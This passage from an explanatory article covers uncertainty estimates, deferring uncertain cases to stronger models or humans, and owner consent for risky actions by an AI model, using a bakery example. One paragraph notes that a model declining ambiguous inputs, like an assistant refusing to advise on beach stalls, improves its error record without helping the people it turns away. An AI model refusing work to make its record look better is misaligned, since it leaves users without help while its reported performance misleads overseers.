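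This is because the two estimates were only weakly separated. The epistemic estimate also correlated with human disagreement, at 0.59, and both estimates rose when the researchers corrupted an image. The epistemic estimate detected corruption with an AUROC of 0.599, averaged over the kinds of corruption, compared with 0.587 for the aleatoric estimate. Inoshita and Ueno acknowledge that the estimates are not fully separate. They also found that ordinary confidence worked better when the only aim was to avoid errors by declining to answer, and they recommend using separate estimates in systems that will respond differently to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Mukherjee and colleagues found clearer differences in text classification, where epistemic uncertainty was associated with the model's errors but the output trained on disagreement was not. The two estimates also selected different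 parts of the model's reasoning for the researchers to correct by hand.

Making fewer errors after deferral doesn't prove that a score measures missing knowledge. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of robot control, points out that rejecting inherently ambiguous inputs also lowers the risk on the remaining ones. An assistant that refused to advise on beach stalls would have a better record on the rest of its advice, but the owners it turned away would be no better informed. A fairer test also counts what happens to the deferred cases.

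### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model

The reviewer can be another model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined a fast 8-billion-parameter reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict. The reward model predicts the difference in reward between two answers and separately estimates its uncertainty, which grows with distance from its training data. If that uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1. Xu and colleagues ignore aleatoric uncertainty when choosing pairs, because a judge may add little where human preferences are inherently mixed.

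On RewardBench, the reward model alone was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 90.6%, compared with 88.2% when the same number of pairs was chosen at random. The uncertain pairs took longer to judge (540 seconds, against 361 for the random pairs), but random routing with the same time reached only 89.1%. The gains in online training were small. With about 18% of pairs routed by uncertainty, the resulting assistant won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, against 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no routing.

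A reviewer can raise accuracy even if it is less accurate than the reward model on average, as long as it is more accurate on the cases it receives. On ordinary chat, DeepSeek-R1 was slightly less accurate than the reward model, at 95.5% against 95.8%. Sending it the most uncertain pairs, which made up 42.5% of the whole benchmark, still raised chat accuracy to 98.3%.

Xu and colleagues compared their method only with random routing in these tests, so the results don't show that epistemic uncertainty is a better guide than total uncertainty or a small margin. The benchmarks also consist of questions that a careful reader can answer immediately. A stronger model may notice that a subscription plan ignores delivery costs, but more reasoning won't reveal how loyal the bakery's customers are if nobody has recorded it.

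### When disagreement is a reason to ask

In medicine, disagreement between doctors is sometimes a good reason to consult an expert. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained models to predict which retinal photographs doctors would disagree about, so that those patients could get a second opinion. Doctors grade the photographs from 1 to 5 for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and a grade of 3 or more means the patient needs a specialist. The doctors disagreed substantially on more than a fifth of the images in the main dataset.

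Raghu and colleagues compared two approaches. The first trains a classifier to predict the distribution of grades and then calculates its spread. The second trains a model to predict disagreement directly. The difference matters when judges see information that the model lacks. Suppose judges unanimously approve of Sunday opening for half the bakeries and unanimously reject it for the other half, because they know which owners have small children. A classifier without that information predicts a 50–50 split for every bakery, so the disagreement calculated from its predictions is as high as possible, although the judges never disagree. A model trained directly on disagreement predicts zero. Raghu and colleagues prove that the direct method is unbiased in this situation. In the tests on doctors, the direct method's best AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the best classifier.

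They then tested the predictions against a better standard. For a separate set of photographs, three doctors graded each image alone, discussed it and agreed on a final grade. The direct method's scores predicted when the majority of individual grades would differ from that consensus, with an AUROC of up to 0.81. The scores also ranked the photographs by this difference about as well as the grades of five doctors did. In one example, doctors' grades for an image varied widely, but the discussion ended with a grade of 1, meaning no disease.

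So some of the disagreement reflected mistakes that discussion could correct. The study didn't test whether second opinions improved patients' health, but it shows that predicted disagreement can be used to find cases where a single doctor's answer is unreliable.

The same reasoning applies to some of the disagreement about Sunday opening. Discussion might settle much of the disagreement that comes from different forecasts, information and readings of the question. Where the judges have different values, it may help them understand each other without making them agree. A developer could therefore use predicted disagreement to decide when to start a short discussion between two judges. If they still disagree once they have the same facts, the question should go to whoever has the right to decide.

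### Consent when the odds are known

An assistant gains nothing by asking the owner when both know the same odds and want the same thing, but that doesn't give it permission to act. Suppose the assistant can sign contracts and is considering an expansion on borrowed money with a known 5% chance of ruining the business. Most owners would expect to be asked, even if the loan had a positive expected value.

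Part of the reason to ask is to get information, because the assistant may know the odds but not how much risk this owner will accept. For A, the outcome and epistemic variances add up to 0.90. An owner who deducts 0.2 times that variance values the stall at 0.42, and one who deducts the full variance values it at −0.30. If the assistant considers both types equally likely, asking is worth 0.15. The owner's answer settles whether she should take the risk, though it doesn't help predict the weather. Once she has stated her tolerance, the assistant gains nothing by asking again for the same reason.

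The other reason to defer is that the human may be entitled to make the decision. Doctors ask for consent to operations whose risks they know well, and they would still have to ask even if they could predict the patient's answer perfectly. Someone who may lose her house because of a decision has a similar claim to make it herself. The off-switch formula can't represent this claim, because it counts only the result. A developer can instead require consent for certain actions, whatever the expected gain.

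An owner who has to approve every order of flour will probably stop reading the requests. Her consent matters most when an action is irreversible or could cause a loss she can't absorb. For small, reversible actions, she can give permission in advance, for example to change suppliers whenever the saving exceeds 2% and the contract allows a month's notice. She then decides what kinds of risk to accept without reviewing each case.

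The assistant must also ask early enough. Lin and colleagues explain that an irreversible step can rule out the better alternatives, so help is usually worth most before anyone commits. An expert's answer about C is worth 0.16 before the bakery spends anything. If the bakery has already spent an unrecoverable 0.40, stopping leaves it at −0.40 instead of 0, and the same answer is worth only 0.07. If the loan puts a husband's half of the house at risk, the assistant also needs his consent before anyone signs.
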